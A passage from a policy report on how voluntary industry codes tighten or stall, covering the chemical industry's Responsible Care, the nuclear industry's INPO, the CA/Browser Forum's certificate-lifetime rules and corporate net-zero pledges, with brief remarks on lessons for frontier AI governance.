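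The 69% estimate is shaky, however. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold, and it implies that members would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members without the code. The model also gives inconsistent estimates of accident rates without the code. The rate is 6.70 per 100 plants for accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of safety rules related to the code, but only 4.31 for a broader category that includes all of those accidents, so at least one figure must be badly wrong.

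Still, a code might plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. Accidents are expensive for companies because they lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Preventing them often depends on managers paying attention, and Responsible Care got them to do so by making chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers. Workers also have good reason to cooperate. Cutting toxic releases, by contrast, usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process, and several of the pollutants were unregulated, so a company that spent the money might get nothing back. Without penalties, the code seems to have helped where members already had their own reasons to comply.

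Even the effect on accidents may not have lasted. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference between members and other companies. They suggest that the code may have worked only in its early years and for those who adopted it first, or that the rest of the industry had caught up. A 1992 federal standard on process safety may have helped it catch up.

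### The move to outside certification

In June 2002 the American Chemistry Council approved a requirement that every member be certified by an independent auditor. It launched the process in 2004 and made certification compulsory from 2005. Members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years. Several pressures had led to this decision.

The first was that the code had become less distinctive as the law caught up with it. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that laws and regulations covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Companies that had finished implementing the practices had no further steps to take under the code, and some members had begun to distance themselves from the programme.

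Customers also wanted more than self-assessment. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The association tried to persuade them that Responsible Care was at least as good. According to Nash, Ford wanted an independent auditor and was sceptical of a verification process run largely by the industry. The association later offered its members a combined certificate, called RC14001, so that a single audit would satisfy both schemes.

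Andrew King gives his research with Lenox some of the credit for the programme's reforms. In his account for the Tuck School of Business, the industry at first resisted their findings, then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and set up a system for disciplining companies that did not comply. He adds that, according to a federal government report, the research played a direct role in these reforms. But King is describing his own influence, and he and Lenox wrote in 2000 that industry leaders were publicly calling the results disappointing and that the programme was already moving towards outside verification. Their study may have strengthened the case for a change that some members wanted anyway. Probably no one could have made that case so precisely if the law had not required companies to disclose their releases.

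The rules changed at about the same time as the checks. The association adopted a security code in 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks, and in 2003 replaced the original structure with a management system. Companies now had to repeat a cycle of planning, acting, checking the results and correcting what had gone wrong. Auditors visited the headquarters and a sample of facilities to confirm that the system existed and that the company could show progress, but they did not require any particular level of emissions.

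The American Chemistry Council approved two more codes, on process safety and product safety, in 2012. Its *Responsible Care Process Safety Code*, updated in 2021, contains six management practices, beginning with leadership and accountability. BIC Magazine's *Chemical industry achieves safety milestone* reported in 2025 that a strategic review would set the programme's next stage. Chris Jahn, the council's president, has said that it is working to bring more artificial intelligence into the audits and to expand its network of community panels, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*. These two plans would change how the council audits and consults but would not limit pollution.

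### Results after certification

If the code had failed to cut pollution because checking was weak, members should have improved once outside audits began. Two studies compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change over the same years at other chemical plants, which had no audit requirement. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affected the whole industry, such as a recession or a new law.

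*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no difference in emissions attributable to certification. A preliminary draft from 2013 had reported a reduction, but the published article did not. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

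The finding on accidents is the weaker of the two because serious accidents are rare. The 2014 version of the study had only 150 over 16 years, about 37% of them at members' facilities, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Both groups of researchers also had to guess which companies were members between 2002 and 2004. Li and colleagues say that the association refused to provide its membership records despite repeated phone calls and emails, even though the programme was meant to win public trust.

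King is more optimistic. He writes that his later research found members were more likely to have environmental management systems that reduce the generation of toxic chemicals. But the article he cites appeared in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it cannot have measured the effects of certification. The studies of emissions and accidents stop in 2010, so they cannot show whether the 2012 codes made a difference.

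The most likely explanation for the disappointing result on emissions is that a company could pass an audit by having a sound system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, even if the goals were modest. Certification made it harder for companies to pretend to follow the code, but it did not make the code's pollution requirements much stricter.

### How much safer are members?

The American Chemistry Council reports better results. It says that in 2024 its members' employee safety record was nearly five times better than that of American manufacturing as a whole and almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. An earlier Council release put the figures at four and three, and Jahn credited the programme and its outside audits.

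The comparison with all manufacturing provides almost no evidence about the code, because making chemicals is different work from cutting timber or packing meat. The comparison within the chemical industry is better. Since the industry average includes members, the gap between members and non-members must be wider than the one the association advertises. But selection could still explain that gap. Members' facilities tend to be larger and to belong to larger companies, which can more easily afford full-time safety staff, so they might have had fewer injuries without any code.

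The claim also seems to conflict with the raw figures on serious accidents, which were more frequent at members' plants in both 1988–2001 and 1995–2010. Both can be true, because the association counts injuries per worker while the researchers counted accidents per plant. For example, if members' plants had 400 workers each and other plants had 100, and there were 1.6 serious accidents a year per 100 members' plants and 1.1 per 100 others, the members' rate per plant would be about 45% higher. But members would have 4 accidents a year per 100,000 workers and the others 11, almost three times as many. Neither measure isolates the effect of the code.

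The studies that tried to isolate the code's effect found a large but uncertain benefit in the early years, no detectable benefit later, and no further gain from certification. However, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a third consecutive year of record low injury rates and a 24% reduction in the most serious class of process safety events. Members may well be getting safer partly because of the code, but a falling injury rate cannot show how much of the fall the code caused.

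The association's environmental figures need similar care. Its *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that greenhouse gas intensity has fallen 14% since 2017 and sulphur oxide intensity 39%. As with the dye works, growth in output can cancel the effect of such cuts on total emissions. A 16% rise in output would offset the cut in greenhouse gas intensity.

### How long each step took

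The table follows the American programme from its ratification in 1989.

| Step | Year | Years since 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Members begin to assess themselves | 1989 | 0 |
| Board sets a deadline and learns which members are slowest | 1996 | 7 |
| Each member must choose a performance goal and report on it publicly | 1998–99 | 9–10 |
| Board decides to rank members, for members' eyes only | 2000 | 11 |
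| Association adopts a security code and approves outside certification | 2002 | 13 |
| Certification becomes compulsory | 2005 | 16 |
| Deadline for every member's first certificate | 2007 | 18 |
| Association approves process safety and product safety codes | 2012 | 23 |

The checks ratcheted, in this report's sense of the term, because the association moved from private self-assessment to compulsory outside audits and kept them. The number of practices also grew. But limits on outcomes stalled almost from the start, and neither the original codes nor the certification introduced in 2005 set a common ceiling on pollution. The closest the programme came was a 1998–99 rule that each company choose at least one goal of its own, which let companies decide what to improve and by how much.

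Other chemical codes took less than sixteen years to introduce outside audits. The distributors voted for compulsory on-site audits seven years after their first code, under pressure from large customers. The Canadian producers made verification compulsory nine years after launch, although the teams included industry experts. They had fewer members to persuade, and a panel of outsiders had pushed for independent checks.

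The threat of law explains the code's origin better than its later changes. Fear of regulation helped produce the code in the 1980s, but the biggest change in how compliance was checked came after much of that regulation was in place. By then, the American association was trying to rescue the value of a label that customers doubted and some members no longer wanted, which fits the reputation account better. The order of events also matches the warning from the free-riding example, because the association asked for more than 100 practices long before it could reliably find out who was following them.

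## The power to exclude in nuclear power and web security

Nuclear power and web security both have voluntary codes that people usually count as successes, and in both industries somebody can cut off a company that ignores the rules. An American utility cannot easily run a nuclear reactor without insurance, and a company that issues security certificates for websites has little to sell once browsers reject them. By contrast, a chemical company that resigned from Responsible Care could go on making and selling chemicals.

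### Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry's institute

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a safety valve stuck open and the operators did not realise it. Essentially the same failure had happened 18 months earlier at another plant, Davis-Besse, where a shift supervisor worked out the cause in time. Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, points out that nobody told the rest of the industry. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

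*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the best-known account of what followed. Its title refers to plant owners' discovery that an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin them all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives an early example. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose bad practice at both companies. Other plant owners pressed them to settle out of court, and they did.

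The owners already had a financial reason to watch one another. Since 1975, federal law had required all of them to help pay for a very large accident at any plant, though only after it happened. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, notes that they formed no effective body to police themselves until a real accident frightened them. Another insurer also covered the plants' liability to the public before 1979, so insurance alone had not prevented the accident.

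### How an inspection works

INPO began inspecting plants within a few years. Around 2010 a typical team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site.

INPO describes its current methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026. Inspectors watch people at work and put control-room crews through simulated emergencies. They compare what they see with standards of "excellence", which often go beyond the law, and give the plant an overall score from 1 (best) to 5. They present the findings to the utility's chief executive in person, and INPO later checks whether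 the plant has fixed the problems. In 2025 INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments such as these inspections.

At INPO's annual conference, its president would gather the chief executives in a private room and reveal every site's score. An executive whose plant had scored 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner that evening, INPO congratulated only the plants that had scored 1. Around 2010, about 40% of sites scored 1, and 10–15% scored 3 or 4. A score of 5 would trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

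This resembles the rankings that Sabel and colleagues proposed, except that the public never sees the results. INPO relies instead on a few dozen people who know one another, understand the scores and would share the consequences of an accident.

### The insurer and the regulator behind the scores

An insurance requirement backs up the peer pressure. Federal rules require plant owners to insure against damage on their own sites, and most of that cover comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the owners control. According to Trout, a company must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy. In principle, an owner that left INPO could try to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, but none had done so by 2011.

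NEIL also charges less to insure plants with good scores. At one time its staff could only look at the scores in INPO's office, but members have since authorised INPO to give the insurer copies of its inspection reports. A company that left INPO would therefore lose much more than the value of membership itself, which solves the problem that limited penalties in the chemical industry. If a member still refuses to act, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. Every company with a licence to operate a commercial nuclear plant has stayed a member, so the threat of exclusion seems to work without anyone carrying it out.

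INPO's most famous confrontation also depended on the regulator. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections and meetings, but was not satisfied with the company's response. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Trout, citing Rees, says INPO brought this about by leaking damning information to the NRC.

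The case established INPO's reputation, though changing the company's leadership had taken more than three years and a government-ordered shutdown. INPO's policy today is to tell a utility about any violation the utility is legally required to report, and to make sure the NRC learns of it if the utility doesn't report it. Trout, drawing on later work by Rees and Neil Gunningham, adds that a standing threat of more regulation may be crucial to sustaining the system.

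Devanney argues that INPO is so much better than the NRC that the NRC could disappear tomorrow without harming operations. Peach Bottom is evidence against this, at least for a company whose managers do not want to listen to INPO.

### Stricter standards and better results

INPO has a routine way of making its standards stricter. When it finds a worrying trend, it can issue a report with recommendations that every member must follow, and inspectors check what each plant has done about them. It did this in 2014 after a run of engineering failures, and later after a rise in operators' mistakes. In 2014 it also began to monitor every plant's data between inspections, and in 2018 it extended the monitoring to head offices. In 2024 it added standards on workers' proficiency and on resilience to threats such as extreme weather.

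The code has mostly tightened, but INPO has loosened one check for the best performers. In 2021 it replaced the evaluation between full peer reviews with a visit by a basic team of four, partly to reduce the burden on plants that were doing well. Weaker plants get larger teams and closer monitoring.

The industry's record has improved a great deal. According to INPO, the median plant is now available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near their lowest ever. But emergency reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. By 2030, INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events", which it regards as precursors of more serious ones. In January 2025 it wrote that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later, INPO executive Jeff Place said in an interview that the industry had beaten its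 annual target every year (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Both statements could be true, but outsiders would need INPO's data to judge.

It is also hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, but every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC was changing too. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation, credits the utilities' safety culture, a strong independent regulator, INPO, and the NRC's greater focus on the largest risks. Devanney, who admires INPO's inspectors, thinks much of the increase in plants' output in the 1980s came from demand catching up with an oversupply of power stations.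 INPO probably helped, since it spread lessons that operators had previously kept to themselves, but nobody has a good estimate of its separate effect.

Aviation is a second case, with less private power to exclude. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) regard industry consortia as key to better safety in both aviation and nuclear power. Customers can put more direct pressure on airlines than on nuclear plants, because frightened passengers can choose not to fly. In the 1950s only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991 there were four or five, although airlines operated at least ten times as many flights.

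In aviation, engineers who work for manufacturers such as Boeing can also approve some technical data on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. This gives the agency expertise it lacks, but it is risky if the agency can no longer overrule the company. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators criticised the agency for delegating too much to Boeing. So private checks may need a strong regulator even where customers care a great deal about safety.

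### Secrecy and newcomers

INPO's members may not pass its reports to outsiders, and they are supposed to keep its documents out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant workers would stop speaking frankly if their words could appear in a newspaper or a courtroom. This is plausible, but the secrecy also prevents people who live near a reactor from finding out its score, and independent researchers from testing whether the scores predict accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

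Devanney argues that large utilities control INPO in practice and have little reason to welcome new rivals. He also complains that INPO has become bloated because no other inspection service competes with it, and that it ignores cost. He would let plants choose among inspection companies that their insurers accept.

New reactor companies are testing how far INPO's influence extends. TerraPower has joined (ANS, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*), but others may not. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion among former NRC commissioners and senior staff, one of whom said that many start-ups were unwilling to join INPO and even disdained it. Place told Gallier that INPO had had little contact with some of the new companies, many of which are developing very small reactors. Some developers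 are seeking authorisation from the Department of Energy instead of the NRC, and INPO has not yet decided what its role will be there.

The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, may also have weakened. Participants in the discussion said that in one year the government removed an NRC commissioner without giving a cause, many staff left, and the White House gained a role in reviewing the agency's rules. Place said that INPO's relationship with the NRC had not changed. If INPO depends on the threat of law, its influence over members should weaken in the next few years. If the insurer matters more, existing plants should keep following INPO's standards, but companies that can do without NEIL's cover may not.

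### Why certificate issuers obey browsers

When someone visits a website over an encrypted connection, the browser checks that it has reached the real site and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a small file in which an outside company, the issuer, vouches that whoever holds a particular cryptographic key controls the site's address. Browser makers keep lists of the issuers they trust. If an issuer is not on a browser's list, people who use that browser to visit the sites of the issuer's customers see a warning instead of the page.

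Issuers and browser makers write common rules in a voluntary body called the CA/Browser Forum ("CA" stands for certificate authority, another name for an issuer). A new rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers, so either side can block it. But browser makers have made the forum's basic rules a condition of getting onto their lists, and each can add its own conditions without a vote.

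To check compliance, browser makers require certificate issuers to pass regular outside audits, and public logs of new certificates let anyone look for mistakes. A browser can also enforce a limit on certificate lifetimes automatically by reading the start and end dates whenever it connects to a site.

In June 2024 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established issuer, after what Google described as a pattern of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Google did not need a vote of the forum or permission from a court to do this. Certificates that Entrust had already issued would keep working until they expired, so its customers did not face a sudden shutdown. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced a similar decision soon afterwards, and in 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

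### From five years to 47 days

A certificate becomes less reliable as it ages, because the site may change hands or someone may steal its key. An issuer can revoke a certificate early, but browsers often don't detect this, because checking takes time and the issuer's server may not respond. The forum's rules have always required issuers to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances, but they don't do so consistently, as the proposal for the latest cut in certificate lifetimes acknowledges. A shorter lifetime limits the damage even when the issuer doesn't revoke a certificate or the browser doesn't detect the revocation.

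| Start date | Longest lifetime | How the limit came about |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 60 months | The forum's first common rules |
| 2015 | 39 months | A later step that the first rules had already fixed |
| 2018 | 825 days | A vote of the forum |
| September 2020 | 398 days | Apple imposed it, and others followed |
| March 2026 | 200 days | The forum's vote in April 2025 |
| March 2027 | 100 days | The same vote |
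| March 2029 | 47 days | The same vote |

The step to 398 days is the most informative. In 2019 the browser makers in the forum supported a cut to that length, but most issuers voted against it and the proposal failed. A few months later Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject new certificates with a longer lifetime from September 2020. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the forum then wrote it into the common rules. The issuers complied once refusing would have meant losing their customers. Little else had changed since the vote, so this is unusually good evidence that the power to exclude caused the tightening.

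In the next vote, by contrast, 25 issuers supported the cut to 47 days, none opposed it and five, including Entrust, abstained (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) also supported it. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, had hoped for this result but not necessarily expected it. The issuers may have learned from 2020 that voting no would only delay the change. Some also had a commercial reason to agree, because they sell software that renews certificates automatically.

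Apple had proposed the new schedule, while Google had earlier promoted a limit of 90 days, according to DigiCert, a large issuer. Under the same ballot, the time for which an issuer can rely on an old check that a customer controls a web address falls from 398 days to 10. According to the proposal, nobody could foresee every effect of such a change, so the forum should announce attainable dates early and leave room to alter them. Like 33/50, the ballot set out its later steps in advance.

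The first cut took effect on schedule on 15 March 2026, as Hicks reports in *47-Day TLS Certificates*. Browser policies may push some issuers ahead of the timetable. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025) tells the university's web administrators to expect a 90-day limit from 31 December 2026, because of how one supplier is applying Chrome's policies. The forum's limit will still be 200 days then.

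### Who pays for shorter certificates

Browser makers benefit from these rules because their users are safer, but website operators do most of the extra work. Operators have no vote in the forum unless they are also issuers or browser makers. Akamai, which sells internet services, estimates that moving from yearly renewal to 47-day certificates will multiply the workload by nine. Renewals will be about eight and a half times as frequent (398 ÷ 47), so the estimate is reasonable for anyone who renews by hand. Software can renew certificates for most ordinary websites, but an organisation whose old equipment cannot renew automatically may have to replace it or risk an outage.

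The browser makers' power is also very concentrated. A decision by Google or Apple alone can destroy an issuer's business, and Google runs its own issuer, so it sets conditions for its competitors. So far the browser makers have mostly used this power to make the web safer. But they could also use it to impose a bad rule, and an issuer that disagreed would have little time to find another way to reach its customers. The forum's public votes and published arguments give some protection, more than INPO gives people who live near a nuclear plant.

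### Why these codes kept tightening

Both codes cover few enough companies for everyone to know who is falling behind. INPO has 22 members, and 34 organisations voted on the 47-day limit. Under both codes, outsiders with the skill to find problems check the companies frequently. The web code also has dates for its later steps, whereas INPO mostly sets dates for results, such as its goal of halving consequential events by 2030.

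But the chemical industry eventually had outside checks too, and its Canadian code covered few companies. A more important difference is who holds the power to exclude. A trade association that expels a member loses that member's dues and perhaps some influence, so it has a reason to be patient. NEIL may have to pay for an accident at a badly run plant, and a browser maker may lose users if it trusts a careless issuer. Both can therefore gain by being strict, and neither depends on any one company it might exclude.

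The power to exclude makes both codes less voluntary than they look. No law obliges a utility to join INPO or an issuer to follow the forum's rules, but a company that refuses may go out of business. The codes are thus poor evidence that an industry will keep a promise to tighten its own rules when members can easily leave. They also took shape under unusual conditions. Nuclear power had had a frightening accident, and in web security a handful of browser makers controlled access to customers. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' joint safety body, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

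## Rising targets and the freedom to leave in corporate net-zero pledges

A company that abandons a climate pledge can keep selling what it sold before, without losing its insurance or having browsers block its customers. Corporate net-zero pledges therefore show what happens when a code gets stricter while its members remain free to leave.

In a net-zero pledge, a company promises that by a distant year, usually 2050, it will release no more greenhouse gas than it removes from the air. Most of the managers who sign will have retired by then, so a serious pledge also sets interim targets for the next five to ten years. Companies sort their emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 is what they release themselves, such as from boilers and lorries. Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity and heat they buy. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, from suppliers' factories to the petrol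 customers burn in a carmaker's cars. It is often the largest and the hardest to control.

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity that began in 2015 as a partnership of environmental and business organisations, decides whether companies' targets are in line with climate science. A company publicly commits to setting a target and then has 24 months to submit it. SBTi may ask for revisions before approving it. More than 11,000 companies now have approved targets, according to SBTi (2026). *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed some kind of climate target in 2025, compared with 34% of companies in the broader Russell 3000, but that many of these targets are at risk.

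### How SBTi's rules changed

SBTi tightened its minimum standard over its first six years. At launch it approved targets consistent with 2°C of global warming. After the UN's climate science panel described in 2018 the likely effects of 1.5°C of warming, SBTi raised the minimum to "well below 2°C", according to ESG Today's *SBTi Raises the Bar for Companies Setting Science-Based Climate Targets*. In July 2021 it announced that from the following year it would accept only targets aligned with 1.5°C, except that Scope 3 targets could still follow the weaker "well below 2°C" standard. UN Global Compact's *Climate ambition* (2021) gives the reasons for the change as urgency and the scheme's success so far.

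In October 2021 SBTi published its first Corporate Net-Zero Standard, under which a company seeking approval for a net-zero claim also needed long-term targets. It revised the standard four times between April 2023 and April 2026, calling each revision non-substantive. The main requirements had stalled, but SBTi did tighten other rules. Furness (2024) reported that in May 2024 it began requiring financial firms to align their own operations with 1.5°C and to aim higher on fossil-fuel financing, where they had previously needed only a policy on phasing out coal for power stations and a yearly disclosure. Five months earlier, however, the campaign group Reclaim Finance had accused SBTi of weakening its net-zero standard for the same firms.

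Version 2.0 of the corporate standard followed in June 2026, after two years of work and two public consultations. It tightened some requirements and loosened others. The table draws on SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026) and on *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026), a side-by-side comparison by Hans and Mooldijk of the NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation.

| Subject | Version 1.3.1 (April 2026) | Version 2.0 (June 2026) | Direction |
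|---|---|---|---|
| Net-zero target | Mandatory | Optional | Loosening |
| Long-term scope 3 target | Mandatory | Optional | Loosening |
| Emissions left over at net zero | At most 5–10% in most sectors | No stated maximum | Loosening |
| Transition plan | Not required | Required, with approval from the company's highest governing body | Tightening |
| Outside assurance of emissions data | Not required | Required for larger companies | Tightening |
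| Assessment of results | None | At the end of each five-year cycle | Tightening |
| Support for removing carbon from the air | Not required | From 2035, larger companies must support removals equal to at least 1% of their emissions | Tightening |

The checks became stricter, but several of the commitments they cover became weaker. Until now SBTi had judged only a company's plan, so a company could win approval and then miss its target without any assessment by SBTi. Under version 2.0 an outside body will assess the result. But SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026), a set of answers to common questions, explains that companies pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis". A company that has fallen behind can reset its target and stay in the scheme if it has used every means available and been open about the obstacles. This already applies to targets set under the old version.

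SBTi also dropped one proposed tightening. A company can currently buy certificates for a year's worth of solar power and count them against electricity it uses at night, when a gas plant may be supplying it. Drafts of version 2.0 would have made large electricity users start matching their consumption with clean power hour by hour in 2030. In the final version, they only have to report how well they match, and those that do well can apply for recognition. SBTi says the practice is new and the best way to use it is uncertain, but Hans and Mooldijk think the scientific case is already clear.

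SBTi's chair, Francesco Starace, defends the new approach in his foreword to the standard. He writes that companies set targets in good faith, then found that meeting them depended on technologies that weren't yet available at scale and on thousands of suppliers they couldn't control. This is a reasonable argument, and requiring companies to show minimum progress before setting their next target gives some protection against abuse. But it is hard to tell a company that tried and failed from one that barely tried. Hans and Mooldijk point out that the old standard had already put Shein, the ultra-fast-fashion retailer, in the same category as H&M despite large differences between their climate strategies. They fear that the extra flexibility will make SBTi better at recruiting companies than at identifying the leaders. Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* raises the same concern but judges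 that the new standard raises the minimum requirements. The two assessments are not fully independent, because the NewClimate comparison adapts Net Zero Tracker's own.

SBTi will also accept submissions under either version from early 2027 until 31 January 2028, and it tells companies that they may find some of the old version's flexibilities attractive. A company that dislikes the new audits can therefore delay them for a full target cycle.

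### The companies that missed the deadline

Between June 2019 and October 2021, 1,045 companies joined SBTi's Business Ambition for 1.5°C campaign and promised to submit targets. Those that promised a net-zero target had until 31 January 2024 to submit it. On 7 March 2024, in its best-known act of enforcement, SBTi labelled the companies that missed the deadline "Commitment Removed" on its public list.

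SBTi's *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024) reports that, of 971 companies analysed, 818 (84%) had set a target or were having one checked, and 284 (29%) had a commitment removed. At least 131 companies belong to both groups. Most of the removals concerned net-zero commitments (235 by the report's count, 239 according to SBTi's *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed*). About 60% of the companies involved had an approved near-term target, so many had produced an acceptable target for this decade but not for 2050.

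Press coverage sometimes made this sound like a broader retreat. edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* listed Unilever, Diageo, Procter & Gamble and Microsoft among companies "retracting their commitments". Microsoft replied in *On Science Based Targets Initiative’s removal of net zero commitment* (2024) that its 2030 goals had not changed and that it still had an approved near-term target.

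About a quarter of the companies that SBTi surveyed responded, and 54% of those named scope 3 as a barrier to setting a net-zero target. Others had lost track of their commitment when staff left, or said they hadn't known about it until SBTi sent its final reminders. The commitment probably had little influence on those companies' investments.

The label was still a tougher penalty than the one it replaced. Before 2023, SBTi deleted companies that missed their deadline from its downloadable public list. Kaspereit (2025), in *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets*, reconstructed the missing entries from the Internet Archive's monthly copies of the website. He found that a researcher who relied on the current list could miss up to a quarter of the companies that took part in the early years. Some members also wanted more enforcement. One complained to SBTi that too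 many of its peers were talking about unvalidated targets.

But the label did not exclude companies from anything they needed, and they could remove it by submitting a target later. It also applied only to companies that failed to set a target, not to those that set one and missed it.

### What happened to the targets for 2020

The best evidence on missed targets comes from an earlier generation of corporate pledges, due by 2020. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025, *Nature Climate Change*) followed 1,041 companies that had reported such targets to CDP, a non-profit that collects climate data from businesses. Together the companies released 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases from their own operations in 2020, about 5% of the world's emissions. The study included only targets that covered at least 80% of a company's scope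 1 or scope 2 emissions and ran for more than three years, whether or not SBTi had approved them. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

By their own account, 633 companies (61%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) failed. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets before the deadline and never said they had met them. Jiang and colleagues call these targets "disappeared". The pandemic does not explain most of these cases, because only 15% of the companies stopped reporting in 2020.

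Some companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. Finnair is an ambiguous case. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's 2020 target was missing from that year's financial statements, which instead promised to halve emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. But when a disappeared target covered total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could check it against the company's published figures, and 63% of those companies would have missed their targets. If the same share held for all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 companies, or 28% of the sample, would have fallen short, instead of 88. Energy companies were especially unlikely to admit failure. Only two reported a missed target, while 39% of the sector's companies had targets that disappeared.

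Only three of the 88 failures received any media coverage, and Jiang and colleagues found no coverage of the disappearances. They also found no significant difference in share prices, media sentiment, shareholder proposals or rating agencies' environmental scores between companies that failed and companies that succeeded. Missing a target therefore usually brought no penalty, even though setting one had improved companies' media sentiment and environmental scores.

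The three exceptions were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, all of which had admitted the failure in their sustainability reports. Shares in Kraft Heinz fell by about 6% relative to the market in the days around an article on its missed target, and FedEx's fell by about 4%. Two cases are weak evidence, because other news could have moved the shares. But if the articles did lower the share prices, the companies were worse off for being honest, since reporters seem to have learned of the failures only because the companies disclosed them.

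Companies in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure or a carbon price met their targets less often, because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies are more tempted to drop a target quietly where failing publicly would hurt them more. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may have been claiming successes they had not earned. The study relies on companies' own reports of progress, which would tend to make the record look better than it was. It also leaves out companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

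### Race to Zero's rule on coal

Banks and investors made their pledges in groups. In April 2021 Mark Carney, the former governor of the Bank of England, launched the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ), an umbrella body for seven alliances of banks, insurers, asset managers and others. According to Energy Monitor, it grew from 160 members at launch to more than 550 by October 2022. Members had to meet the criteria of Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that set minimum standards for net-zero pledges by companies, cities and other organisations.

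In June 2022 Race to Zero tightened those criteria. Under its *Starting Line and Leadership Practices 3.0* (2022), members had to recognise that net zero requires phasing out all unabated fossil fuels (those burned without capturing the carbon), publish a plan within 12 months of joining, and bring their lobbying into line with their pledge. An accompanying guide specified that the fossil-fuel rule meant no new coal projects. Existing members had until June 2023 to adapt. The campaign was also developing a way to remove members who persistently failed to comply.

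GFANZ's leaders welcomed the change. In *Statement on “No New Coal”*, Carney, his co-chair Michael Bloomberg, and Mary Schapiro, who ran the alliance's secretariat, declared that there was no rationale for financing new coal projects. Many members were far from this position. A British member of parliament later told Carney that only 60 of the 240 largest GFANZ members had any policy against supporting companies developing new coal projects, and she described just 11 of those policies as robust.

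By September JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America were threatening to leave, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg News. Race to Zero then deleted the explicit reference to new coal and added that members must "independently find their own route" to the 1.5°C goal. In October the chair of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, the GFANZ group for banks, told the alliance's 119 members in writing that Race to Zero could not impose requirements on them (American Banker's *Bankers told they can ignore binding fossil-finance restrictions*). Later that month GFANZ stopped requiring its members to follow Race to Zero.

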